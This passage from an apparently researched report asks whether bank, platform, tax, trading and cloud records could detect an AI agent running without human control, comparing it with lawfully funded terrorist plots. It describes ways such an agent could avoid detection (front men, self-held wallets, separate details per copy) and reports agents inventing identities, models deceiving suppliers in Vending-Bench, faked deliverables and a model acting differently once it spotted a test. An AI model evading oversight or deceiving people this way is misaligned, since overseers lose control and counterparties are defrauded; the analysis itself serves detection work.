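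Supporters of this view can reply that a front man is still better than nobody. Police can question him, a court can punish him, and he can often close the account. The risk of prison should also put off many people who would otherwise sign. These are good points, but they mostly help after someone has become suspicious, and they don't help the bank identify which of its software companies has a front man.

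Lying to a bank about who controls an account may bring an agent's income within the laundering rules even if its work is lawful. Someone who knowingly misleads a US bank in this way may be guilty of making a false statement to a bank, or of bank fraud if the lie is part of a scheme to defraud it. Section 1956 lists bank fraud among the crimes whose proceeds it covers, so a prosecutor could argue that the company's later coding fees were proceeds of that fraud. A court might well reject that argument, since the clients paid for code and the bank lost nothing.

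### Wallets without a bank

The other main objection is that an agent may not need an account. Anyone who holds a crypto wallet's private key, including a program, can receive and send tokens without a bank. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software in which a language model either controls the key directly or has permission to sign with it. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, says in The Defiant's *Visa Bets on Agentic Commerce With CLI Payment Tool for AI Agents* that AI agents can own crypto wallets but can't open bank accounts. He runs a crypto exchange, so he has an interest in the comparison, and "own" is the wrong legal word, but he is right that an agent can use a wallet without being able to open a bank account.

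Most agents with wallets still act for someone. Mao and colleagues rank agents by autonomy, and even at the highest level humans set the goals and constraints. But a wallet works the same way whether or not the agent acts for anyone. For this reason, Gong expects agents to experiment first with decentralised finance, a set of crypto services that run as programs on a blockchain and let software transact without a customer account. Gong doesn't claim that this makes decentralised finance safer.

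Identity checks apply again when the tokens reach a regulated firm, such as an exchange that turns stablecoins into dollars. In the European Union, the exchange must also check, for larger transfers, whether a self-held wallet belongs to the customer using it. An agent that has to pay a landlord, a laboratory supplier or a cloud provider in ordinary money will probably meet one of these checks, and if it uses a front man, his name will be on the form.

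Stablecoins also have issuers, which are identifiable companies. Under the GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, issuers count as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act and must be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. An issuer can therefore freeze the balance in a self-held wallet without knowing who controls it. However, it needs an order that identifies the tokens or the wallet, and the authorities would need a reason to seek one against a wallet that receives payments for honest work.

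## Whether financial checks have found lawfully earned terrorist funds before an attack

Police who investigate terrorism have long had a similar problem, because many attackers pay for their plots out of wages, savings or loans. Two detailed studies, one of the September 11 plot and one of 40 jihadist cells in Europe, suggest that banks can rarely spot these people from their transactions alone. Bank records become much more useful once someone else has named a suspect. If banks could spot such attackers without that help, they could probably also spot an AI agent that earns its money lawfully.

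The published evidence may leave out some cases where financial checks worked. Suspicious activity reports are confidential, and a plot stopped early because of one might never have reached a court or a newspaper.

### The September 11 hijackers' accounts

Roth, Greenburg and Wille (2004) studied al Qaeda's money in *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a staff report for the 9/11 Commission, the US national inquiry into the attacks. The commissioners didn't formally approve the text. Roth, Greenburg and Wille estimate that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, of which about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' US bank accounts.

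The 9/11 plot is only a partial match for an agent with lawful earnings, because al Qaeda supplied nearly all the money and investigators never established where al Qaeda got it. *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, the 9/11 Commission's appendix to the study, reports that one hijacker worked part-time at a petrol station for about a month, earning $6 an hour. It also reports that another, Marwan al Shehhi, received a salary from the United Arab Emirates' military, which was sponsoring his studies in Germany. An accomplice apparently used that salary to wire him a little over $10,000, or 2% to 3% of the plot's cost. The case therefore mainly tests whether a bank can recognise a dangerous customer who uses an account normally.

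The hijackers opened accounts in their own names, using their passports. They made occasional large deposits followed by many small card payments and cash withdrawals, which is how many foreign students use their accounts.

A helper in Dubai named Ali wired the September 11 hijackers $119,500 in six transactions, including one of $70,000. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who led the plot, was unhappy about that transfer because he thought its size would alert the security services. Ali, who worked for a computer wholesaler, wasn't worried because he knew Dubai computer companies often moved such amounts. The transfer went through without trouble.

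No bank filed a suspicious activity report on any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks. The 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that no bank should have, even with hindsight. They also looked into a press report that the Emirates had warned US officials a year before the attacks about a large transfer to the hijacker Shehhi. They found no evidence of a warning and heard that the central banker who had made the claim later backed away from it.

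A Florida branch of SunTrust Bank probably came closest to noticing something. In June 2001 Shehhi tried to cash a cheque for $2,180 there. His identity documents showed different addresses, and the staff thought his signature didn't match the one on file. The manager refused the cheque and told other branches to watch the account for fraud. SunTrust never considered reporting him to the government, because it had no evidence that he had done anything illegal. The alert came from a routine check for bad cheques and had nothing to do with where his money came from or what it was for.

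After the attacks, the FBI drew up a profile of the hijackers' finances. They had arrived at banks in groups, called themselves students, received wires from the Emirates, and spent heavily on flight schools and air fares. *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, the chapter on banks in the 9/11 Commission's study, points out that the profile might catch an exact repeat of the plot but that the next one would probably look different. The large banks spent two years searching for a profile themselves and failed, as Donohue also describes.

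### Plots paid for with wages

Emilie Oftedal, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, provides evidence closer to the worked case in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (2015). She used court documents and media reports to study 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. She chose them from 110 known cells because their plots were the best documented, so they may not be typical of the rest.

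Of the 40 cells, 29 had at least some lawful income. The most common source was members' own salaries, welfare payments and savings, which 58% of the cells used. Only about a quarter had support from an international terrorist organisation. Nineteen cells were entirely self-financed, but some of these may have had criminal income, because Oftedal counts money from members' own crimes as self-financing.

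Most of the plots were cheap. The last column of the table shows how long the agent in the worked case, saving $2,500 a month, would take to reach the top amount in each range.

| Estimated cost of plot | Number of cells | Time for the agent to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent before police intervened | 3 | None |
| Under $100 | 3 | About a day |
| $100 to $1,000 | 4 | 12 days |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 | 4 months |
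| $10,000 to $20,000 | 5 | 8 months |
| Over $20,000 | 3 | More than 8 months |
| No estimate possible | 2 | Unknown |

In Oftedal's figures, three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. The figures leave out ordinary living costs, and they are too low for plots that the police stopped, since they include only what the cell had already spent. To detect a plot this small, a bank would have to notice a few months of savings from an ordinary job.

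Oftedal's main example of lawful funding is a group the press called the Doctor Cell. In June 2007 Bilal Abdulla, a junior doctor in Scotland, and Kafeel Ahmed, an engineer, left two car bombs in London that failed to explode. The next day they drove a car into the terminal at Glasgow airport.

Abdulla's salary and savings paid for most of the plot. He also received £1,300 in cash from another doctor, who had raised most of it by asking a friend to repay a loan. That doctor said he didn't know what the money was for, and a court acquitted him of all charges. The group had about £12,000 available from April to June and probably spent £7,000 to £8,000 on the attacks. The largest costs were £3,450 for five used cars and roughly £2,000 in rent for the house where they built the bombs. They bought the materials in more than 20 shop visits, mostly with cash.

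None of this would have looked odd to Abdulla's bank. A young doctor received his pay, rented a house and withdrew cash to buy used cars. The police started looking for the men only after finding the failed bombs. The attacks cost about $14,000 to $16,000, an amount the agent in the worked case would save in around six months.

### Whether honest money is what hides a plot

Oftedal found that 53% of entirely self-financed cells managed to carry out their attacks, compared with 21% of those that received outside support. Self-financed cells had no financial links to known terrorists, which probably made them harder to detect. They also tended to be smaller and to plan simpler attacks, so their funding may explain only part of the difference.

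But she found that cells that raised money through theft or drug dealing carried out their attacks as often as the others. Criminal income doesn't seem to have exposed many of them, so clean money may not be the reason the lawfully funded cells escaped notice. The sample is small, and it includes petty crimes that may have produced too little cash to draw a bank's attention. Still, her results suggest that contact with people the authorities already knew was a greater risk to a plot than criminal income.

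Self-financing also became more common. None of the five cells from before 2002 financed itself entirely, but 44% did in 2002–2007 and 61% in 2008–2013. Oftedal thinks tighter financial controls after September 11 may be part of the reason, because they made it harder for al Qaeda to send money to local cells. If so, the controls worked against one type of funding but pushed plotters towards another that is harder for banks to detect.

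*Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, a later study of Islamic State's influence by Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal, found that funding patterns were fairly stable but that more plots had money from abroad. Even so, *Funding in Place* (Bauer and Levitt, 2022) describes a shift over the previous decade towards attackers who raise money where they live, including individuals and small cells who fund themselves.

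### Reports that came first

Banks filed some reports that may have concerned terrorist money before anyone gave them a name to look for. In January 2002 FinCEN published an analysis of reports from its files that included five cases of possible terrorist fundraising. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, the typical triggers were deposits split to stay below $10,000, money collected through many channels and sent to a few people abroad, and more activity than the account's stated purpose could explain. These are signs of money laundering, and the cases involved people FinCEN called "nationals of countries associated with terrorist activity."

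The reports show that a bank can notice a fundraiser who moves money the way a launderer does, but a careful fundraiser doesn't need to move it that way. The Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, sent $3.2 million overseas in 1999 and $3.7 million in 2000. The US government listed it as a supporter of terrorism in 2002. A charity that sends donations to war zones looks much the same to a bank whether or not someone at the other end diverts part of the money.

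In at least one American case, the first warning came from companies that handled the goods. In February 2011, the FBI arrested Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas who had come to the United States on a scholarship and was trying to build a bomb. According to the US Department of Justice, a chemical supplier reported his order of phenol, which he could have used to make an explosive, and the freight company due to deliver it also alerted the authorities. His money was lawful, but he drew suspicion because he was a private individual ordering an industrial chemical.

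A supplier of laboratory equipment might notice something similar about the software company in the worked case. But the Doctor Cell's petrol, nails and gas canisters were ordinary goods. A cell that planned to bomb a Strasbourg Christmas market in 2000 spread its chemical purchases across 48 pharmacies.

### What bank records can do once there is a name

Bank records could have helped the US government find two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, before the attacks. The government had reason to believe that both were al Qaeda operatives in the country, but their banks didn't know this, and the FBI didn't know where they banked. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used their debit cards to pay for hotel rooms. On 27 August 2001, Hazmi used his card to buy tickets for the flight he would help to hijack.

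With quick access to these records, the FBI could also have connected all five hijackers on that flight. Hazmi and the pilot, Hani Hanjour, had opened accounts at the same bank at the same time and given the same address. Another hijacker had done the same with Hazmi at a second bank.

Finding a suspect's funds before an attack depends on searching thousands of banks quickly, which investigators had no way to do in 2001. Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act now lets the Treasury require financial institutions to check whether they have dealt with a particular person. At the time of the study, institutions had two weeks to report a match, and investigators then needed a subpoena to get the records. In one terrorism case, investigators had found two accounts by ordinary methods, and a section 314(a) request turned up 19 more.

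The searches were still clumsy. One medium-sized bank had to email 28 people to answer a single request. A name could also match many people. An official at one large institution said that 85 people in New York City alone were called Mohamed Atta.

The 9/11 Commission's staff wrote that the FBI's rapid tracking had several times helped to prevent attacks in a foreign country, but they don't describe the plots. Oftedal lists five European cases in which a US programme that collects data on international bank transfers helped with prevention or investigation, but her source is the US Treasury, which runs the programme. In two of the five cases, the Madrid and London bombings, the data can only have helped after the attacks.

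The authorities knew about some of Oftedal's plotters for reasons unrelated to their bank accounts. Swedish and Danish security services watched one group for months before arresting its members in December 2010 over a plan to attack a Copenhagen newspaper. One member's bank records helped show in court where the men had been, but the trial didn't establish where their leader had got the $20,000 in cash he was carrying.

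Knowing a suspect's name doesn't guarantee that authorities will stop an attack. French security services had noticed Mohammed Merah's links to extremists by 2006, but they didn't watch him closely, partly because they thought a petty criminal was an unlikely terrorist. In March 2012 he shot and killed seven people.

### Neumann and his critics

Peter Neumann, a professor of security studies at King's College London, started a public argument about the value of the war on terrorist financing when he argued in *Don't Follow the Money* (2017) that it had failed. He said there was no evidence that it had ever stopped a terrorist campaign, and that governments should shift their focus away from the financial sector. In a version republished by the current affairs magazine Majalla as *The Problem With the War on Terrorist Financing*, he notes that banks struggle to identify suspicious transactions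 without the names of terrorists or their financiers. He also thinks that driving terrorists out of the financial system has made it easier for them to move money unseen.

Matthew Levitt and Katherine Bauer of the Washington Institute, a think tank, called this "bad advice". In *Can Bankers Fight Terrorism?* (2017), they accept that financial measures are no panacea but think critics overlook how much these measures contribute to national security. Danielle Camner Lindholm, who co-wrote another reply, argued more modestly that financial tools were only ever meant to be a small part of a larger strategy, according to the American Security Project's *ASP Senior Adjunct Fellow Danielle Camner Lindholm in Foreign Affairs*.

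Much of the disagreement is about what would count as success. Neumann asks whether financial controls have ended a terrorist campaign, which is a very demanding test for any single tool. His critics can point to investigations in which financial records helped, but these cases don't show that banks can identify a terrorist on their own. Roth and colleagues had already judged in 2004 that completely choking off al Qaeda's money was "essentially impossible" but that tracking it was a very effective way to find operatives and disrupt plots.

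Both sides can therefore be right, but Neumann's argument is stronger for lawfully earned money. His point about names fits the hijackers and the Doctor Cell well. Governments still have a reason to make banks check who their customers are, even if transaction monitoring seldom finds a terrorist. Hazmi and Mihdhar opened accounts in their own names, which would have been extremely useful to anyone looking for them, and pushing such people out of the banking system would have removed that evidence.

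The monitoring may also deter terrorist financing. The 9/11 Commission's staff thought it helped prevent open fundraising for terrorism and forced terrorists and their sympathisers to move money secretly, which raised their costs and risks. The staff considered this effect significant, though nobody could measure it.

### What carries over to an AI agent

Financial checks would miss an AI agent's ordinary transactions in almost the same way they missed the terrorists'. The Doctor Cell's finances looked normal because Abdulla, who paid for most of the plot, really was a doctor. Ali's $70,000 transfer looked normal for a computer business. The agent's company in the worked example really does sell software, so a large payment for cloud computing would look normal too.

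The success of financial checks on known names carries over less well to AI agents. A terrorist has usually had contact with other people before he plans an attack. Of the ten cells in Oftedal's sample with support from international terrorist groups, nine had a member who had trained or fought abroad, and such contacts gave intelligence agencies a chance to identify that member. An uncontrolled agent may have no travel history, no past before it opened its first account, and no associates other than its clients, who know it only as a supplier.

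If investigators got a first lead, financial records could still help them. They could start with the front man or the company instead of the agent, and might find that several copies of an agent shared an address, a front man or a cloud account, much as the hijackers shared addresses. The first lead would probably have to come from outside the bank, for example from a developer who discovers that a model is missing or a cloud provider that sees strange traffic, as happened at Alibaba. An agent that gave each copy separate details would be harder to trace even with a lead.

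The biggest difference is how long the spending has to continue. The Doctor Cell incurred most of its costs in about two months. A suicide attacker has no expenses after the attack, so freezing his account then achieves very little. The agent in the worked case has to pay $3,500 a month to keep running, or $42,000 a year, which is more than twice the known cost of each of Oftedal's plots except three.

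In this respect the agent is more like a terrorist organisation than a cell. Roth and colleagues put al Qaeda's budget before the September 11 attacks at about $30 million a year, of which the plot used only a small part. Islamic State had to pay its fighters and run a territory. According to RUSI's *Counter-Daesh Financing Has Been a Convenient Distraction*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, Iraq withheld the salaries of civil servants in areas the group held and kept some currency dealers out of its dollar auctions, and the group cut its fighters' pay. Islamic State was also under military attack, so it is hard to tell how much the financial measures contributed to the pay cuts. Still, losing income can harm an organisation with regular bills in a way that it can't harm a man with a knife and a few hundred dollars.

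Regular bills also give investigators more time, though investigators would still have to learn that the agent existed. If they learned this a year after it started, they could probably still find it paying the same cloud provider and ask that provider to shut it down.

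## What records freelance work, trading and selling services leave

Investigators who knew about the agent in the worked case would want to see its records. Its company takes in $3,000 a month from freelance coding, $1,000 from trading and $2,000 from selling data, and pays $3,500 to a cloud provider. Different firms keep the records of each. Most do so to get paid, settle disputes or satisfy a tax authority, and only some have to check them for signs of wrongdoing.

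### Freelance work

To find coding jobs, the company registers with a freelance site. A large site such as Upwork collects a name, an address and tax details, and may ask for an identity document and a selfie or video call, so its records would probably include the front man's name and face. Sites do this mainly to keep out fraudsters and to meet tax rules. In the European Union, Article 30 of the Digital Services Act also requires all but the smaller platforms to collect contact, identity and payment details from traders who sell to consumers, as a consumer-protection measure. It does not cover sites that serve only business clients.

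These checks seem to stop at least some agents. An agent called Pip complained on DEV Community, a site for programmers, that every legitimate platform it had tried required human verification, paid too slowly or blocked its submissions. It said it had fixed real bugs in the hope of $250 bounties but had earned nothing, and it asked readers for a dollar. Nobody seems to have checked these claims.

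An agent can also lie. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes an experiment in which two agents had to earn money on a simulated internet, where a second language model made up the websites and emails. Both agents were told they would "die" if they ran out of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. One agent started with 10,000 tokens and the other with a million.

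Neither agent earned anything. The poorer agent kept reminding itself to stay lawful. When asked for its real identity on a simulated work site, the richer agent invented a name, a birthday, a US address and an education. It also claimed work experience it couldn't back up when applying for a $120 spreadsheet job. Each agent had only one run and both suspected a simulation, so the results don't show how often agents lie. But a site's identity file could be false even if the work that followed was genuine.

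After registration, the site stores the client's brief, the contract, the messages and the delivered files. On Upwork's hourly contracts, a time tracker takes a screenshot about every ten minutes and counts keystrokes and mouse clicks, so that the client can check the hours. Clients have access to the records of their own projects, while the company running the site has access to the records of all projects. American police generally need a warrant to read the messages, but can get the account holder's name and payment details with a subpoena.

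The client then pays the site, which takes a fee and sends the rest to the company's bank or to a payment firm such as PayPal. This creates at least three records of the same money: the client's statement, the site's ledger and the payout account. Only the payout account is sure to be held at a reporting institution, and it may show a single monthly payout of $3,000 instead of a dozen jobs.

### Tax reports on freelance income

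A US payment platform must send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a Form 1099-K for anyone who receives more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions in a year. Congress restored these thresholds in July 2025, after the IRS had spent several years preparing for a $600 threshold.

The agent earns $36,000 a year from freelance work, which is over the first threshold. But at $250 a job, that is only 144 jobs, too few to meet the second, so federal law doesn't require the form unless clients pay in instalments. Some states set lower thresholds. A business that pays a freelancer directly must separately report payments of $2,000 or more in a year, up from $600 before 2026, though generally not if the freelancer is a corporation. The company owes tax on the income whether or not anybody sends a form.

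An Irish company doing the same work would leave a fuller record. DAC7, the EU directive on platform reporting, has applied since 2023 and has no minimum reporting threshold for services. Each January the site reports the seller's name, address and taxpayer number, the account it paid, and the number and value of jobs in each quarter. If a seller ignores two reminders to supply the required details, the site must close the seller's account or withhold payment, but only after 60 days have passed.

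DAC7 defines a personal service as work "performed by one or more individuals", which, read literally, excludes work done by a program. This gap probably makes little difference for now, because a platform operator who thinks a human did the work will report the payment anyway.

Tax authorities can't share this information freely. The IRS generally needs a federal judge's order to give tax return information to investigators of a non-tax crime, with exceptions for terrorism and for emergencies that threaten someone's life. EU governments have more freedom. A 2023 amendment lets them use the tax information they exchange to fight money laundering and terrorist financing, but they aren't required to search it for that purpose.

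### What agents have earned from freelance work

Agents have become much better at freelance projects since 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. The benchmark's human judges compare an agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 now passes on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The leaderboard has no results yet for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

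Even 15.8% might not cover the cost of trying. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the projects' average value as $632.60 and the median as $200. If Fable 5 were equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive projects, each attempt would earn it an average of

$$0.158 \times \$632.60 \approx \$100$$

The testers let the agent spend up to $150 per project. To earn $3,000 a month at these rates, it would have to attempt about 30 projects, which would cost $4,500 if it spent the full budget on each.

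A real agent could do better, because it might spend much less than the limit and could choose jobs it's good at. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, and that they don't do worse on projects that take humans longer. Scale Labs found that the early successes were concentrated in a few areas, including audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. This supports the reply by Qu and colleagues that an agent needs only one narrow line of work that pays.

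On the other hand, the benchmark supplies the projects and leaves out work that requires dealing directly with clients. An agent can also deliver dishonest work. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, while its actual 3D model was misshapen. A client who paid for a picture of the model wouldn't have received one, so the fee wouldn't be lawful earnings under the definition used here.

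The best-documented sale by an agent is much smaller. In September 2026 another agent called Pip, apparently unrelated to the one on DEV Community, emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who works on AI ethics. According to SMARTmania, Pip introduced itself as an AI agent about 12 days old looking for small paid jobs, and offered portraits, voice recordings and web research. It had enough funds for about two and a half months. Shevlin paid it $50 for a two-page text about its existence so far and how it saw itself.

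Pip runs on iLands, a platform that gives agents a memory, a workspace and a budget of tokens. An agent that runs out of tokens enters Deep Rest, a mode that pauses it but keeps its memory, until a human or a new commission tops up its budget. People set up these agents, so it isn't clear that Pip operates without human control. But the company's founder told one email recipient that a review had found no "human orchestration" behind the emails he received.

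Shevlin is an unusual customer because he is interested in AI minds. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), by a journalist who received more than a dozen pitches in three days, reports that the agents typically wanted around $25 to do his research. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) reports that one agent offered to fact-check an article for $20. Many of the agents wrote to people about how little they earned, and one suggested the story "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying".

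Visa's agent wallet might produce better evidence, but nobody has published figures for agents' earnings. According to Faisal, the jobs that Visa promotes include 15-second video adverts, music, paid surveys and market research. Tasks paid 10 to 50 OUSD when the wallet launched. At those rates, an agent would have to complete 70 to 350 a month to pay the worked case's cloud bill.

Payments through Visa's wallet also leave an unusual combination of records, because the agent's pay arrives on Tempo, a blockchain built for payments, while Visa's card check ties the agent to a cardholder. Each agent has its own signing key, so a firm with access to both sets of records could probably tell which of one person's 25 agents did a particular job.

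### Trading

A stockbroker identifies the company and its front man much as a bank does, and a regulated crypto exchange has to identify its customers too. For every order, both then record what the customer wanted to buy or sell, when, at what price, and whether the trade went through.

Much of this also goes to regulators. US brokers and exchanges report their orders to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that regulators use to reconstruct trading in stocks and options. In the European Union, investment firms report each completed trade to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. The report identifies the client and has a field for the algorithm that made the investment decision. That field only covers algorithms inside the investment firm, so it wouldn't identify a customer's own trading program.

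Brokers must also examine their trading records for reasons other than tax. EU firms that arrange or carry out trades must have systems to detect insider dealing and market manipulation, and must report suspected cases. The EU's crypto rules contain a similar duty, and US brokers and stock exchanges run comparable surveillance. For example, staff look for traders who place large orders and then cancel them to move the price. An agent that buys at the market price and later sells at a profit does nothing that staff would need to report, and nobody in this process has to ask what it will do with the profit.

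For tax purposes, US brokers report stock sales on Form 1099-B and, since 2025, crypto sales on Form 1099-DA, though they can generally skip customers that are ordinary corporations. The amounts on the stock form can be much larger than the company's profit. If the agent made its $1,000 by buying shares for $49,000 and selling them for $50,000, the form would normally show both of those amounts.

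The EU's crypto reporting law, DAC8, is newer. It is based on the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework drawn up by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Since 1 January 2026, exchanges in the EU have had to collect each customer's name, address, tax residence and taxpayer number, and to total their purchases, sales and transfers, including transfers to wallets outside the regulated system. Governments have until 30 September 2027 to share the first year's reports with each other, so this source isn't much use to investigators yet.

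DAC8 might not reveal who controls the agent's company, either. An exchange normally has to identify the people who control a corporate customer and report those who live in participating countries. This doesn't apply to an "active entity", roughly a company that gets most of its income from ordinary business instead of investments. Only a sixth of the agent's income comes from trading, so its company would probably qualify, and the tax report would then name the company but not the front man. The exchange's customer file should still have his name, because anti-money-laundering rules require it.

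The clearest public test of how well agents trade with real money is now a year old. In Alpha Arena, which the research firm Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six language models each traded $10,000 in crypto derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Two made money, the better one about 22%, and the other four lost between roughly 30% and 63%. The contest was too short to separate skill from luck, and current models may be better. Still, an agent with $10,000 would need to make 10% every month to match the trading income in the worked case.

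Some agents have held far larger sums, though not always because they traded well. Marino and Juels describe Terminal of Truths, an agent whose wallet contained a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT. The agent promoted GOAT online, and its holding rose to more than $1 million. A person who promoted a company's shares this way while hiding that he owned them would draw scrutiny from market regulators.

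Two other agents in the same paper lost money. One meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked the other into sending $100,000 of cryptocurrency. Both losses left public records, because anyone can look up transfers on these blockchains. A bank customer who made the same mistakes would probably have had a better chance of recovering the money, but nobody outside the banks would have seen the transfers.

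### Selling services for ordinary money

To sell its data service to customers who pay by card, the company needs an account with a payment processor such as Stripe. The processor asks for the company's legal name and taxpayer number, its bank account, a description of what it sells, and details of its owners and a person who represents it. It asks partly because it may have to refund customers whom a seller cheats. Card networks and the processor's partner banks also require it to check sellers, and many processors are reporting institutions themselves.

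The processor then records each sale, refund and complaint. If the agent had 100 subscribers who paid $20 a month, the processor would see 100 regular payments each month and perhaps an occasional dispute. A sudden run of complaints would lead it to investigate. Unlike payments through a freelance platform, card payments have no minimum for reporting on Form 1099-K, so the IRS should learn about the company's income even though it is only $24,000 a year.

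### Selling services for stablecoins

An agent can also sell data to other programs, which may want to pay a cent at a time. Card fees make such small payments impractical. Marino and Juels mention x402, an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that went almost unused for decades. A purchase works like this:

1. The buyer's program requests some data from the agent's server.
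2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the token it accepts and a wallet address.
3. The buyer's program uses its private key to sign an authorisation for that amount, then repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server, or a company known as a facilitator, checks the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain.
5. The server sends the data.

The blockchain keeps a permanent public record of the two wallet addresses, the token, the amount and the time. At one cent a request, the agent's $2,000 a month would come from 200,000 payments, or nearly five a minute. If each payment had its own entry, anyone could add up the agent's data income to the cent without a subpoena.

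A freelance site keeps the seller's name, the brief and the price in one place. The public entry for an x402 payment shows the price, but not a name or a description of what the buyer got. That description may exist only in the logs of the buyer, the seller and perhaps the facilitator. In the worked case, one of the few accounts of what the agent sold could therefore be on the agent's own server.

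A name may enter the record later, if the agent cashes out its tokens at a regulated exchange. Some buyers will also want the seller's name at the time of sale, because a European business generally can't reclaim value-added tax without an invoice that identifies the seller. The facilitator's duties are less clear, and probably depend on whether it ever controls the money or only passes on a signed instruction.

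Marketplaces for agents could add to these records. In June 2026 the crypto exchange OKX opened one where agents find and hire each other and pay in dollar-pegged tokens (Ramesh, 2026, *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*). People can put agents on it without registering a standard OKX account, so OKX may not have its usual identity file. But agents build lasting reputations there, and OKX plans to run anti-fraud checks within the system. OKX could therefore have a long history of an agent's jobs without knowing who runs the agent.

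### What agents have earned from running a business

The Automaton project is the most explicit attempt to build an agent that pays its running costs from its own sales. Its creator, Sigil Wen, announced it in February 2026 as the first AI that "earns its existence". Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* explains that each Automaton starts with a crypto wallet, from which it must pay for its servers and computing. It can create products, launch websites and sell services. It stops if the wallet reaches zero, and it can use some of any profit to start a copy with its own wallet.

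Pplware reports no revenue for the agent, so Automaton is evidence that someone has designed a self-funding agent, but not that one has succeeded. The design could make the money easy to follow. If the wallets were on an ordinary public blockchain, a copy's first deposit would be traceable to the agent that created it.

In December 2026, AgentMarketIndex published estimates of revenue from services that agents sell to each other, calculated by multiplying the number of calls to each service by its list price. This method overstates receipts when a seller offers discounts or free trials, or calls its own service to test it.

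Simulations give a better idea of whether current models could run a business, but not of whether real customers would come. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can by finding suppliers and ordering stock by email. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515. It gains about $1,250 a month, half the surplus of the agent in the worked case.

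Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, all tested in September. All three deceived their suppliers. Opus invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments.

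Some of this would be fraud or close to it in a real business, and the money might then count as criminal proceeds. Qu and colleagues worry about this kind of drift. The suppliers would also have their own records, such as unpaid invoices, and a reason to show them to somebody.

The models may behave differently with real money, because some can detect that they're in a test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it finished twelfth.

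### The cloud bill

The agent's largest single payment is its $3,500 monthly cloud bill, which takes 58% of its income. Its earnings come from many clients, buyers and trades, but in the worked case it pays one company for all its computing.

The bank sees only the provider's name and the amount. The provider knows who opened the account, how they pay, what kind of machines they rent and for how long, and which network addresses they sign in from. If the agent rented more computing power for a cyberattack, the provider could see which machines it added, and perhaps that they were sending traffic to unfamiliar networks.

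How much anyone could learn about the agent's plans depends on where its model runs. If an AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model, that company receives the text the agent sends and produces the replies. AI companies often keep such text for about 30 days and check it for misuse. If the agent runs a downloadable model on a rented machine, no AI company receives the text, but some of it may remain on the machine's disk, which investigators could ask a court for permission to search.

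The company running a platform such as iLands may have records of both the commissions an agent earns and the tokens it spends. Banks and cloud providers normally have only one of these two kinds of record.

The cloud bill should also appear on the company's tax return as a business cost. That leaves a profit of $30,000 a year, on which an American corporation would owe $6,300 in federal tax at the 21% rate. A human officer has to sign the return under penalty of perjury, so the front man would either sign another document or leave the IRS with reports of card income and no matching return.

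No general law requires a cloud provider to check its bills for signs of crime. Providers do look for stolen cards, unpaid accounts and hacked machines, because these cost them money. Alibaba Cloud's security alerts led researchers to the mining agent. The table covers the worked case's income and spending under current US and EU rules.

| Source | Record | Holder | Must anyone examine it for non-tax reasons? |
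|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance work | Identity file, contracts, messages and delivered files | Freelance site; each client has its own part | Generally no, though larger EU consumer platforms must check who their traders are |
| Freelance work | Payouts | Bank or payment firm | Yes, for suspicious activity |
| Trading | Identity file, orders and trades | Broker or exchange; regulators get many of the stock trades | Yes, for suspicious activity and, in most regulated markets, market abuse |
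| Services sold by card | Merchant file, sales, refunds and complaints | Payment processor and its bank | Yes for the bank, and for many processors |
| Services sold for stablecoins | Wallet addresses, amounts and times | Public blockchain | No for the public record itself; an exchange must check customers who cash out |
| All three | Tax reports and returns | Tax authority | No |
| Cloud computing | Account holder, invoices, machine use and sign-ins | Cloud provider | No general duty |
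| Cloud computing and other purchases | Payee, amount and date | Bank, card issuer or payment firm | Yes, for suspicious activity |

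## Whether those records can single out an AI acting without permission

An investigator who already suspected the agent's company could learn a lot from its records. Without that suspicion, finding the company among millions of others is much harder, because somebody would first have to choose a pattern that uncontrolled agents show and most lawful businesses don't.

### Possible signs

An agent might deliver work and answer clients at all hours, and finish more jobs than one person could. It would probably spend most of its income on computing, and its account would show no payments for groceries or rent. Nobody seems to have published a test of these signs on real accounts, but it is fairly easy to work out who else would show them.

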